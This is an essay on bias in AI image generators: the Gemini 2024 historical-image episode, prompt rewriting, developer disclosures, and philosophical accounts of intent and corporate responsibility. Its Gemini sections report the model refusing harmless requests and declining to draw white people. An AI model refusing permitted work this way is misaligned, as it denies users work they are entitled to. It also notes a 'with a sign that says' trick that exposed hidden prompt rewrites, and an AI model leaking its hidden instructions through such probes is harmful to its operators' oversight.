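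The best results came from looking up the event in Wikipedia and adding the relevant facts to the prompt. As the table shows, this made the pictures at least as accurate as those generated without a diversity instruction. However, the method searched Wikipedia with the same kinds of query that the researchers had used to create the correct answers, so the facts it added were probably close to those answers. The experiment shows that DALL·E 3 can follow historical facts when the prompt includes them. A product would also have to recognise which requests need such facts and find the right ones for requests that no researcher had prepared.

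OpenAI's later test of historical and similar prompts, described earlier, produced much higher scores, but the two tests are not comparable. OpenAI limited its test to subjects where it expected no variation, such as the founding fathers, while many of Wan and colleagues' events were more obscure or involved several groups. OpenAI also said the GPT-4o tool had "saturated" the test, meaning the test had become too easy to reveal further progress. Neither test measures how often ordinary users get a historically false picture.

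Rewriting prompts can worsen results even when the subject isn't historical. Popular AI describes a study in which 1,891 people wrote prompts to reproduce target pictures. Automatic rewriting reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%, because it altered requests that people had worded carefully. That figure covers all kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't measure the effect of diversity rules alone.

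### What developers disclose in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 addendum on the GPT-4o image tool is still the most informative recent document. When a prompt did not specify a group, OpenAI aimed for the tool to reflect "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of always showing the most common group. It hoped eventually to adapt the people in the pictures to the user's location. When a user did specify a group, the tool was supposed to follow the request, even if that made the picture historically inaccurate.

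OpenAI planned to measure its progress partly with Shannon entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of results is. For two genders, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of men. If all twenty pictures for a prompt show men, H is 0. With nineteen men and one woman, it is 0.29, and with ten of each, it is 1. The GPT-4o tool averaged 0.27 for pictures of individuals and 0.95 for pictures of groups. OpenAI wrote that it did not expect either extreme. But the score is highest at an even split, so a company that works to raise it is moving towards that baseline whether or not it endorses it.

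In the addendum, OpenAI also said it intended to change its method by adding more diverse examples to post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model that has already learned from its main dataset. Unlike written instructions, this kind of change leaves no text for a user to extract. Conitzer and Leben see an advantage in written instructions because outsiders can read them, criticise them and point out mistakes. They also report the opposing argument that a company should leave out such instructions so that everyone can see the bias in its data. Diverse examples in post-training would hide that bias just as well and would be harder to inspect.

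OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, and version 2.5, from September 2026, don't mention a demographic intervention, so it is unclear whether the company carried out this plan. It may have built an intervention into the model, moved it to another stage or dropped the idea.

Google's statements are hard to interpret for a different reason. The company tuned Gemini in 2024 to show a range of people, but it is unclear whether the measures described in its recent model cards serve a similar purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* reports the use of "diverse synthetic captioning", meaning captions written by AI, to help the model represent "a wide variety of concepts". Those concepts could include groups of people, or only objects and styles, but the new captions could affect who appears in either case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, another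 model card, lists factuality among the model's remaining weaknesses, which is relevant to historical pictures but does not identify a cause.

Even a clear disclosure can go out of date quickly. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google replaced the model behind its image editor, Google Pics, within about three days, without changing the product's name.

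Users of OpenAI's developer interface can still check the prompt-rewriting stage. The interface automatically revises image prompts and returns the revised text with the picture, according to Popular AI. If someone asks for "a firefighter" and the revised prompt specifies "a Hispanic woman", the rewriting step added those traits. If the revised prompt still specifies only "a firefighter", the traits of the person pictured came from a later stage, most likely the image model. The revised prompt doesn't show whether the model learned them from its original data, from a reward model or from examples that the developer added to make its pictures more diverse.

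## The Gemini images of 2024: what the record shows

Gemini's pictures of German soldiers are the best-known result of a demographic intervention that went wrong. The evidence about cause and intent is unusually rich, including the pictures, statements from three senior people at Google, and accounts from current and former staff. Google conceded within days that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. People still disagree about how far the company meant this to go, whether anyone there knew about the results before launch, and why Gemini often refused to draw white people.

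### From launch to pause

Google launched image generation in its chatbot app, formerly Bard and now Gemini, at the start of February 2024. On the evening of 20 February, X users began to share its stranger results widely. These included Black Founding Fathers, a woman as pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). People also posted odd results for prompts unrelated to distant history, such as the founders of Google and "a happy man".

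Google first responded with a statement on X acknowledging "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", according to AllSides' *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024). At that point, Google promised to improve the historical pictures. Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) reported that the company had paused the feature by midday on 22 February. The pause covered all pictures of people, not just historical ones.

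Raghavan published the company's explanation the next day. On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff about the episode and promised to relaunch the service in the coming weeks. On 2 March, the company's cofounder Sergey Brin discussed the episode at AGI House, a venue in San Francisco. Google began to let users generate pictures of people again in late August 2024, much later than Pichai had suggested, starting with paying subscribers.

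### What Google admitted and what it denied

Raghavan admitted that the diversity tuning lacked exceptions, which could lead Gemini to draw a Black soldier in a German uniform of 1943. He also admitted that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time. It refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive, so it could fail to draw anyone at all.

He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate historical pictures or to refuse to draw any particular group. He gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request Gemini should follow. He described the app as separate from Google's underlying AI models, including Imagen 2, which the app used to generate images. This suggests that the fault lay in something Google had added for the app, though he did not say so directly.

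Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, who had approved it or what tests Google had run. The words "over time" are also ambiguous. If the model became more cautious during development, testers could have noticed before the launch. If that happened in the three weeks after the launch, even thorough tests beforehand might have missed the change.

Pichai's note was harsher in tone but less specific. He wrote that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public. He did not say what had caused the bias, but he promised better launch processes, more robust evaluations and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google presumably thought its existing checks were too weak.

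Brin was the most direct about testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*, reported him saying that Google had "definitely messed up on the image generation" and that this was "mostly due to not thorough testing". He added that Google did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended this.

That last remark was about text, though critics and defenders often quote it as if it were about the pictures. Brin went on to say that any text model would produce some answers that seemed far left, and named ChatGPT and Grok as examples. Google did know of a cause for the pictures, which Raghavan had given a week earlier. Brin also said Gemini was already "at least 80% better" on Google's test cases, but users can't learn much about the pictures from that claim, because he did not say what the percentage measured and Gemini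 was still not drawing people for the public.

### The case for a deliberate political choice

On 22 February, before the writer Mike Solana had any inside information, his publication announced that Google's tool had "erased white people from human history" (Pirate Wires, 2024). He then interviewed unnamed Google employees for a longer article. *Google's Culture of Fear* reports that, according to people close to the project, the Gemini team had been warned about "overdiversification" before the launch.

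His sources also said that when a user asked for a picture, Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model that rewrote it to add diversity. Google had trained this smaller model on examples written by a third model, which worked from a "preamble" several pages long. A request for an auto mechanic might become separate requests for an Asian mechanic, a female African American mechanic and a Native American mechanic. One source estimated that the team spent half of its engineering hours on this work.

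Some outside evidence supports the claim that Gemini rewrote prompts. Phan writes in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* that nobody outside Google knew this for certain, but that the pictures strongly suggested it. Users also described revealing the added words by ending a prompt with "with a sign that says". In one example, a request for a historically accurate medieval English king reportedly produced a sign reading "black african", which the user had not typed.

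If Solana's account is right, the intervention was elaborate and deliberate, but that does not mean Google wanted false historical pictures. They could have been an unintended result of the design. A small model trained on examples tends to copy the patterns they share. If most of the examples added an ethnicity to the prompt and few left it unchanged, the model would probably add one to a prompt about a medieval king too, even if no one had written a rule about kings. Solana does not report what the examples contained, so this is only a possibility.

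Much of the rest of Solana's article is hard to reconcile with a deliberate choice about the pictures. He describes a company in which "nobody's in charge", and says that the Gemini team did not build on the Search team's existing policies and lost or ignored offers of help from other teams. None of his interviewees could name a person responsible for the failure. This looks more like a policy that many people extended and nobody could stop. Solana's account is still a serious criticism of the company, and partly a political one, since he says that employees were afraid to challenge its diversity programmes.

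*Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) makes the cultural argument more fully. Former employees told Block and Reingold that diversity goals affected hiring and that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. In 2020, 88% of political donations by Google employees went to Democrats. Such a workforce might well be slow to object to a diversity rule or to notice that it had gone too far.

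This is evidence about the company rather than the product. Shaun Maguire, the most prominent source, left Google's investment arm in 2019, more than four years before the launch. A spokesperson for that arm called his claims about its hiring "baseless". A former Google AI researcher who asked not to be named said that a model reflects the people who trained it and the decisions they made, which is true whether those decisions were careless or political.

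### A rushed release and a failure to think through uses

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Google had rushed the release and missed its own target. Google was under pressure to catch up with OpenAI. It released Gemini Advanced, the paid version of its chatbot, and announced the next model, Gemini 1.5, about a week later. Simple, ordinary requests produced the faults without repeated attempts, so even a short test should have found them.

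Mowshowitz distinguished between what the team wanted, what was good for Google's users, and what the team got. The team may have wanted more variety than many users did, but he gave it the benefit of the doubt and assumed it had not wanted this much. Like most commentators, he was judging the team's attitudes from outside. His follow-up, *The Gemini Incident Continues*, describes one sympathetic reaction as illustrating a mindset that was "doubtless present at Google", but this is an inference.

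Brin's comment about testing and Pichai's promise of better launch processes both support this account. Solana's report complicates it, because a team that had been warned about "overdiversification" did not need a test to discover the problem, although it may have needed one to learn how serious it was. Haste could also explain why the team launched despite the warning.

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, traced the failure to an earlier stage of development. Writing in Time, she argued that developers should begin by listing who will use a system, what for, and how people might misuse it. Historical pictures were an obvious use. In her view, Gemini treated every request the same way, when it should have distinguished requests for historical scenes from requests for a varied group of people.

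Mitchell thought the team had done well to foresee that an untuned model would show too many white people in neutral or flattering situations, and had probably added a component to counteract this. But she thought it had not done the same work for requests in which the people should be white. She suggested that Google could easily foresee bad publicity from a bias towards white people, while the problem of context was subtler and got less attention.

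She guessed that the gap existed because people with expertise in how others use technology had less power than engineers. Solana's sources gave a nearly opposite account, in which Google's Responsible AI team championed the rewriting system and the Trust and Safety team was more pragmatic. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can give great weight to a diversity policy while ignoring staff who would have asked how it applied to a picture of the Founding Fathers. But if the team had received a specific warning, then the problem had been foreseen before the launch, and lack of foresight doesn't explain the decision to go ahead.

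### An overcorrection of biased data

Baum and Villasenor see the Gemini pictures as one of several cases in which an attempt to correct earlier biases backfired. Phan calls such fixes "brittle", but thinks developers often have few alternatives, because retraining a model is usually impractical.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Meta. Baum and Villasenor note that users also criticised its generator, Imagine, for showing racially diverse Founding Fathers. If a second company made the same mistake, Google's internal culture is less likely to be the whole explanation. The comparison is limited because big technology companies recruit from similar places and their staff may share political views. But they also share the technical problem of restricting a diversity rule to the prompts where it is appropriate.

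Overcorrection is a better explanation for why Google added the rule than for why the rule was so strong. To measure how much correction was needed, researchers would have to compare Imagen 2's pictures with and without Google's additions, but Google's public explanation includes no figures for this. Overcorrection is also compatible with each of the other accounts, since a developer can overcorrect because it has political reasons, is in a hurry, or has not thought about history.

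### Ordinary prompts, refusals and the pause

Although the accounts overlap, taken alone they lead to different expectations:

| Account | Ordinary prompts | Requests for white people | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political choice | Few white people, whatever the subject | Refusals as a matter of policy | Slow, or limited to the worst cases |
| Rushed release | Variety, with many kinds of error | Some refusals, by accident | Fast once the public noticed |
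| Failure to foresee uses | Variety that suits some requests and spoils others | Errors where the team had not considered the request | Fast, followed by a long repair |
| Overcorrection | More variety than the untuned model | Gemini should follow them, because the user has named a group | No clear expectation |

All four accounts predict that Gemini would vary the people in a picture of football players, but they differ on how often white people should appear. Block and Reingold report that requests for popes, Nazis, knights and Founding Fathers produced exclusively people of colour. But Phan reproduces a response to a request for the King of England that contained four pictures: a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. A rule that always excluded white people would not have produced that set.

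Nor does a set without white people show that such a rule existed. Suppose Gemini chose at random among four groups for each picture, and white people were one of the four. The chance that none of the four pictures in a set would show a white person is

(3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. Users who got such a set had more reason to post it than users who got a mixed one. If ten sets in a row contained no white people, the even rule would be very hard to believe, because the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. An auditor could have run that test in an afternoon, but once Google paused the feature, outsiders could no longer do so.

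The pictures of soldiers are evidence against a political aim, at least in their own case, because someone who wanted to flatter minorities would not choose to show them as Nazis. According to Solana, members of the Gemini team came to see these pictures as the main problem because they were offensive to people of colour. He thought this showed how little the team cared about leaving white people out. But their reaction also suggests that the system was applying its rule regardless of the subject, and that the team disliked the result.

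The refusals are harder for Google to explain. Brown reports in *What Google Gemini’s Race Controversy Really Means* that Gemini would not draw a white pope when asked but would draw a Black one. Gilliard (2024) wrote in *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis* that it seemed to "actively resist" drawing white people at all. Michigan Public and Mitchell also describe difficulty getting pictures of white people. A rule that adds variety when the user has not named a group cannot explain this, because these users had named one.

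Raghavan's second fault, excessive caution, could explain this only if the caution was uneven. A model equally cautious about every mention of race would have refused both requests for a pope. One innocent possibility is that the safety training contained many racist requests for white-only pictures, and the model learned to treat "white" as a warning sign. Another is that someone wrote a rule discouraging such pictures. Raghavan denied that Google wanted to exclude any group, but he did not explain why users noticed the problem so much more with one group than with others. The political reading is strongest here, though its supporters also rely on examples that users chose to post.

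Google switched off pictures of people within about two days of the first widely shared posts. The speed of the pause does little to show whether Google intended the pictures. A company that was surprised and embarrassed by them would be expected to act quickly, but a company that had wanted them would also have had good reason to withdraw them. The episode prompted a fall in the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that Quiroz-Gutierrez puts at $90 billion and Solana at more than $70 billion.

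Those two days also measure how quickly Google responded to bad publicity, not to the problem itself. The feature had been available for nearly three weeks, and if Solana's sources are right, the team knew about the problem before its release. The six months Google took to begin restoring pictures of people are more informative, because it could probably have deleted a single instruction much sooner. The delay is consistent with a system of several interacting parts, such as the one Solana describes, but Google may also have been very cautious about a second embarrassment.

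The evidence best supports a deliberate diversity policy that Google applied far too broadly and did not test well enough. Google has admitted most of this. The report of a warning before launch comes from unnamed sources in an openly hostile article, but it is specific, and Raghavan's post does not contradict it. The claim that Google wanted the false historical pictures has much less support. Whether anyone chose to make Gemini reluctant to draw white people remains open.

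### The documents that would settle it

Politicians have asked Google for more information. In a letter to the company, Senator Lummis's office cited Raghavan's post and Pichai's note and questioned Google's commitment to responsible development. In March 2025, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed sixteen technology companies, including Alphabet, according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. The committee sought five years of communications with the Biden administration about "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" in AI.

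Those records could show whether officials had pressed Google to make its products more diverse, but they are less likely to show how Google's staff wrote the rules for Gemini. The same applies to an earlier congressional inquiry into the conduct of federal agencies. Its final report runs to 17,000 pages and includes interviews with Google officials, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House weaponization panel releases 17000 page report exposing two tiered system*. A US executive order has since cited images like Gemini's, but the order is evidence of how the government understood the episode, not of what happened inside Google.

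The most useful document would be the diversity preamble that Solana's sources described, together with the training examples written from it. An instruction to vary people unless the prompt determines their identity would support Google's account and suggest that the smaller model had failed to learn the exception. If the preamble contained no exception for history, Mitchell's account would be more plausible. An instruction to avoid white people, or to leave them out of positive pictures, would be strong evidence of a political choice.

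An undated Google slide about its AI principles lists several bodies that might have kept records of the launch: review committees for individual product areas, a central Responsible Innovation review committee, an Advanced Technology Review Council, a product inclusion function and DEI councils. Difficult cases could presumably be escalated to the Advanced Technology Review Council. Minutes from these bodies could show whether the warning about "overdiversification" reached anyone with the power to delay the launch, and what reason that person gave for going ahead. A need to meet a deadline would lead to a very different conclusion than a judgment that the results were acceptable.

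Two sets of test results would answer most of the remaining questions about cause. One is a count of the people Imagen 2 drew from the same prompts with and without the rewriting step, which would show how large the original skew was and how far Google overshot. The other is Gemini's refusal rate for pairs of requests that differed by one word, such as "a white pope" and "a Black pope". If Gemini refused requests for white people much more often, investigators would next need to read the safety rules and the examples used to train the model. An explicit rule would show that somebody chose the difference. Without one, investigators would have to check how people labelled the examples and whether anyone noticed the difference before the launch.

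## When a biased output counts as intended

Google denied that it had wanted Gemini to produce false pictures, while its harshest critics said the company had done it on purpose. Neither position covers a developer who knows the output will be biased and doesn't care, or one who suspects it and doesn't check. These possibilities require different evidence and justify different amounts of blame.

### Five ways to produce the same pictures

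Suppose a fictional company, Tessel, tunes its image generator with a reward model. After the tuning, the generator draws a man whenever someone asks for "an engineer", and Tessel releases it. The versions of this story differ only in what Tessel's managers knew and wanted.

In one version, Tessel's managers chose the reward model because it would remove the women, so they intended the result. They may think engineers ought to be men, or they may only believe that customers pay more for pictures that match their expectations. Even in the second case, the male engineers are intended as a means to profit and are not a side effect. A practical test is what the managers would have done if women had kept appearing. They would have looked for another reward model.

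In another version, the managers chose the reward model because it made the pictures more pleasing. Before the launch, a tester told them that every engineer in the pictures was now a man, and they went ahead. They foresaw this result but didn't aim for it. Their plan didn't depend on the engineers being men, so they would have been just as satisfied if half had been women.

Now suppose nobody counted, but a colleague warned the managers that reward models often change who appears in the pictures. The managers recognised a real chance of a skew and launched without checking. This is recklessness if the risk was unreasonable, which depends partly on how hard it was to avoid. Here it was easy to avoid, because twenty pictures would have been enough to reveal the problem. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce twenty pictures of men in a row only about once in a million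 attempts. The reported warning to the Gemini team about "overdiversification" would be evidence of recklessness or of foresight, depending on how specific it was.

Managers are negligent rather than reckless when they never think of a risk that a careful developer would have thought of. The standard of care depends on what people in the field know, so a developer has much less excuse for overlooking the problem now than in 2021, before OpenAI's report on its filters and the best-known audits. Some philosophers doubt that people deserve blame for a risk they didn't notice. Michael Zimmerman has argued that ignorance excuses a person unless it results from an earlier choice the person knew was wrong. On that view, Tessel's managers would be to blame if they had knowingly cut the testing budget too far the year before, but not if they had simply never thought about the risk.

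Finally, suppose Tessel paid a reputable laboratory to count the people in its pictures, and the laboratory mixed up two folders and reported an even split. Tessel didn't know about the bias and wasn't to blame for not knowing. It still has to fix the generator, because the pictures are still biased.

Tessel is innocent only until users post the pictures and it learns about the skew. If it is still selling the same generator a year later, it is doing so knowingly, even though the code hasn't changed. An accusation that a company "knew" therefore needs to include when it found out.

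Calling a biased output intentional requires a description of what the company meant to do. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a man can know he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. He then saws the plank intentionally without intentionally damaging Smith's property. In the same way, Google could have intended to vary the people in Gemini's pictures without intending to misrepresent the German army of 1943.

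### Whether every output is a choice

Some critics think distinctions like these excuse developers too easily. They argue that no output is unintended, because developers choose the data, the training method and when to release the model.

The premise about choices is sound. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) reject what they call the neutrality thesis, that an algorithm, like a hammer, carries no values and only its use can be good or bad. Developers who build an algorithm for a task treat that task as worth doing, and when they optimise it for some measure of success, they treat whatever scores well as better. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson similarly argues that parts of an algorithm's design are inherently value-laden, using programs that predict reoffending as her example. A developer who tunes an image generator towards human preference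 scores likewise puts pleasing pictures ahead of anything the scores leave out.

But people can express values through a choice without intending all its effects. Someone who chooses to drive to work wears down the tyres, but doesn't drive in order to do so. The argument would also imply that developers intended the six-fingered hands early image generators often drew, since they had chosen the data, the method and the release date for those too. If "intended" includes those hands, it no longer distinguishes some outputs from others.

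A more careful version of the argument applies only to skews that the developer knows about. Once Tessel's managers have seen the count, they can retrain the model, rewrite prompts, delay the launch, warn users or do nothing. On this view, if they do nothing, they have decided to leave the skew in place. The internet's photographs may explain how the skew arose, but customers are still getting it partly because the managers chose not to act.

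The advocacy group Public Citizen argues in *Racism In, Racism Out* that algorithms in general do not correct for human bias, and that in many cases they will reproduce racial inequity unless someone deliberately designs them to account for it. If so, a manager who knows about a skew and leaves it alone can predict the result about as well as one who builds it in.

The best reply is that Tessel did make a decision but did not aim for male engineers. A company that allows a result will act differently from one that aims at it when circumstances change. Suppose a supplier offers Tessel a reward model that costs the same, produces equally pleasing pictures and also makes the generator show women as engineers again. Managers who had merely allowed the skew would have no reason to refuse, but managers who wanted it would turn the offer down. Anyone trying to predict or change Tessel's behaviour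 needs to know which is true.

Treating knowledge of a bias as intent would also reward developers for not testing for it. OpenAI measured how far men predominated in its GPT-4o pictures, published the figure and released the tool, so by this standard it intended the skew. A rival that never measured its own skew, which might be larger, would not have intended it. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge is a serious fault, as defenders of the argument can point out, but it is different from wanting the pictures to show mostly men.

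Inaction can still be evidence of an aim, and how strong it is depends on what a repair would have cost. Suppose an outsider starts by giving a 5% chance that Tessel wants its engineers to be men. A company that wanted this would reject every repair. If the repair is expensive, a company with no preference might also reject it half the time. After seeing Tessel reject it, the outsider should raise the estimate to

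0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. If the repair is free and works well, a company with no preference might reject it only one time in twenty. The estimate then becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.51

or about 51%. The starting figures are invented, but the comparison holds for any similar ones. Refusing a costly repair says little about what a company wants, and refusing a free one says a lot.

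Tessel is therefore responsible for a skew that it knew about and left in place. It is fair to say that Tessel decided to release the image generator with that skew, but claiming that Tessel wanted the skew would require more evidence.

### Bias without a biased intention

The standard classifications of bias sort it by source and treat intention separately. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out the most influential one in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996). They reserved the word "bias" for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly, and divided it into three types. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers turn human matters into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears after release, when people use the system in a setting it doesn't suit or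 when society changes.

Preexisting, technical and emergent bias can all occur in an image generator. Captions that mostly pair "engineer" with men carry a preexisting bias. If the network's depth enlarges that imbalance, it adds a technical bias. A rule for varying the appearance of present-day firefighters produces an emergent bias when users start asking for historical scenes. Friedman and Nissenbaum noted that preexisting bias can enter a system through someone's conscious effort, or unconsciously and despite good intentions. Identifying the type of bias therefore may not show whether anyone intended it.

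Fazelpour and Danks define bias more neutrally, as a systematic departure from a chosen standard. For an image generator, that standard is the baseline. An algorithm can be statistically biased, morally biased or both, depending on the standard, and the same code can be biased at one university and unbiased at another.

A university that wants to predict which students will succeed could introduce bias at four stages of the project without anyone wanting minority students to do badly. The university first has to define success. If it uses first-year grades, its predictions may disadvantage minority students who face extra difficulties in their first year, whereas second-year grades might not. The data can also be misleading, for instance if the university measures need with a survey that it hands out only at the counselling service. While building the model, the developers have to decide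 which errors matter most. After release, the university may use the model in a place or for a purpose it wasn't built for.

The first of these stages is easy to overlook in an image generator. Fazelpour and Danks describe "omitted payoff bias", where developers leave an important goal out of what the system optimises. For example, a reward model that scores only how pleasing a picture is does not account for who is in it. They also warn that attempts to remove bias create new opportunities for it, because people must choose a measure of fairness and decide what to sacrifice for it. A demographic intervention can go wrong in this way even if everyone has good motives.

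In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson makes the fullest argument that bias does not require a biased intention. She describes a simple program that predicts whether people are good or bad with computers. A programmer gives it examples of people whose ages and abilities are known. For each new person, the program finds the five examples closest in age and applies the label most of them have. If the older people in the examples are mostly bad with computers, the program will label a new older person the same way.

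The code contains no rule about older people. It only calculates distances between numbers, as it would to tell skis from snowboards by length and width. Yet the program behaves as if it contained the stereotype. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit". The examples might be skewed because the programmer sampled badly or because a prejudiced person labelled them. They might also accurately record a society that has given older people fewer chances to learn.

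She makes the same point about people. Three colleagues might each help an elderly woman called Jan join a video interview. One believes that elderly people are bad with computers. Another sincerely believes they are as good as anyone else, but helps anyway and can't explain why. The third has never considered Jan's age and helps because Jan trusts Fox News, whose viewers have a median age of 65. All three treat Jan the same way, so she can't tell from their help what any of them believes. Someone who sees only a generator's pictures of male engineers similarly can't tell what led it to produce them.

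Fox News is a proxy here, a feature that stands in for another one. Johnson argues that proxies make bias hard to remove, because a program barred from using race can use postcodes instead and produce similar results. If Tessel deleted "man" and "woman" from its captions, its model might still connect "engineer" with beards and short hair. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't sincerely try to fix the bias.

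Stinson objects that Johnson deals only with biased datasets. The experiments in which deeper networks exaggerated a mild imbalance show that the rest of the system matters too. But they extend Johnson's conclusion more than they undermine it, since a network's depth, like a distance calculation, involves no intention. More importantly, Johnson shows only that bias can exist without a biased intention. A developer may still have wanted the bias or been careless about it, even if the code contains no sexist rule.

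In this work Johnson also uses "bias" in a neutral sense. Any system that generalises from limited evidence has to favour some conclusions over others, so it must have biases, many of them harmless. Calling a generator biased in this sense does not imply that anyone did something wrong. People who argue about image generators often switch between this sense and the accusatory one without noticing. Johnson's later survey, *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024), examines attempts to find a single concept of bias that works across philosophy, psychology and AI.

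A bias that nobody intended can still be wrong. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, draws on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not they see it as demeaning. Hellman also denies that the discriminator's intentions determine whether it is wrong. On this view, a generator that showed one ethnic group only as servants could wrong its members even if the developer had never thought about them. Intent would still affect how much blame the developer deserved.

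### Whether a company can intend anything

So far, "Tessel knew" and "Tessel wanted" have meant that its managers knew or wanted something. Real companies have thousands of people who know and want different things, which raises the question of whether a company itself can intend anything.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent. In their view, a group is an agent if it forms goals and beliefs in a stable way and acts on them. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers at Tessel vote on whether to delay the launch. They agree that a delay is justified if and only if the skew is both real and serious.

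| | The skew is real | A skew like this would be serious | Tessel should delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority inconsistently accepts both reasons for a delay and rejects the delay. To act rationally, Tessel needs a procedure that can overrule the majority on at least one question. If it votes on the reasons and follows the result, it will delay the launch although two of its three managers oppose this. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not simply a copy of its members' attitudes.

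If they are right, the evidence for a company's intention lies mainly in its procedures: the targets it sets, the tests a product has to pass and the reasons it records for its decisions. An engineer's private hope to see more men, or more women, in the pictures isn't Tessel's aim unless it affects what Tessel does. Sceptics reply that only people have minds and that "Tessel intended" is shorthand for what certain employees intended. They too would have to look at who approved what, so the disagreement matters less for an investigation than for philosophy.

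A harder case is a company that produces a harmful result although none of its employees did anything very wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, named this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Nissenbaum later listed it among the barriers to accountability in computing. At Tessel, one team might buy captioned pictures without knowing how the company will tune the model. Another might choose the reward model without seeing the captions. A manager might approve the release after reading a report on picture quality. Each would know part of the explanation, but none would know enough to foresee the pictures of male engineers.

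List and Pettit argue that a group can be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and has control over what it does. Tessel could have required somebody to count the people in its pictures. Its failure to do so is a fault in how it organised itself, even if no employee was negligent. If Solana's sources were right that nobody could name a person responsible for the Gemini pictures, that would be a reason to examine how Google had organised the work, not to excuse the company.

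Some causes of the skew lie outside any company. Photographers took the pictures, website owners wrote the captions, volunteers rated what they liked, and employers hired mostly men as engineers. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) addresses injustices that arise this way, when many people follow ordinary rules for ordinary reasons. Sweatshop clothing was one of her main examples. She argued that people who take part in such a process share a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) similarly argues for a collective duty to counter bias in software and remedy its social origins.

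Young argued that when many people share a responsibility, those who have more power over the process or benefit more from it have more to do. Here, that points towards the developers. This was her reply to the worry that no one will act on a responsibility everyone shares. She also kept the ordinary idea of guilt for people who commit identifiable wrongs, so if Tessel had set out to remove women, it could not defend itself by blaming the photographers.

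### What people call intentional

Most people who accuse a developer of acting on purpose do so without applying a philosophical theory, and experiments show that their judgement depends partly on whether they like the result.

The classic study is Knobe's (2003) *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In both, a vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits, and the chairman approves it, adding that he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. In one story he has learned that the programme will harm the environment, and in the other that it will help.

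The chairman has the same knowledge, motive and indifference in both stories. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people with a story about a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire, and 77% called the harm intentional while 30% called the benefit intentional. Across both experiments, people rated the harmful characters' blame at an average of 4.8 out of 6 and the helpful characters' praise at only 1.4.

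The samples were small and came from one city, but the finding has held up well. Many Labs 2, an international project that repeated 28 psychology studies with thousands of participants, found the same asymmetry in 2018.

According to the review *The Knobe Effect*, some researchers explain this pattern by what our concept of intentional action contains, and others explain it without appealing to that concept. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman took the second approach, suggesting that people say "intentionally" partly to express blame. Knobe replied that moral considerations play an important role in how people ordinarily use the word. Philosophers had already disagreed about whether side effects can be intentional. Knobe reports that Michael Bratman's theory allows some to be, whereas Alfred Mele's ruled this out until Mele changed his mind in response to an early version of Knobe's paper.

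Bratman argued that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, a distinction that ordinary speech blurs. The chairman may harm the environment intentionally because he knowingly causes the harm, even though it isn't his goal. A critic could say on this view that Tessel intentionally excluded women when it released an image generator it knew was skewed. Many listeners would take this to mean that Tessel wanted women excluded, which would be false.

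The Knobe effect matters especially for image generators because people disagree about which results are harmful. Suppose a developer adopts a rule for some other reason, knowing that it will also put more women in pictures of engineers, and that half the public considers this a harm and half a benefit. If both halves answered as Knobe's participants did, 82% of the first half and 23% of the second would call the change intentional, even though they agreed about what the developer knew and why it adopted the rule.

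The figures may not apply directly to real developers, because the chairman was certain of the result and said he didn't care about it, while a developer may have had only a vague warning. But when the facts are less clear, people's attitudes to the result can probably influence their judgement more.

### Judging algorithms and the people behind them

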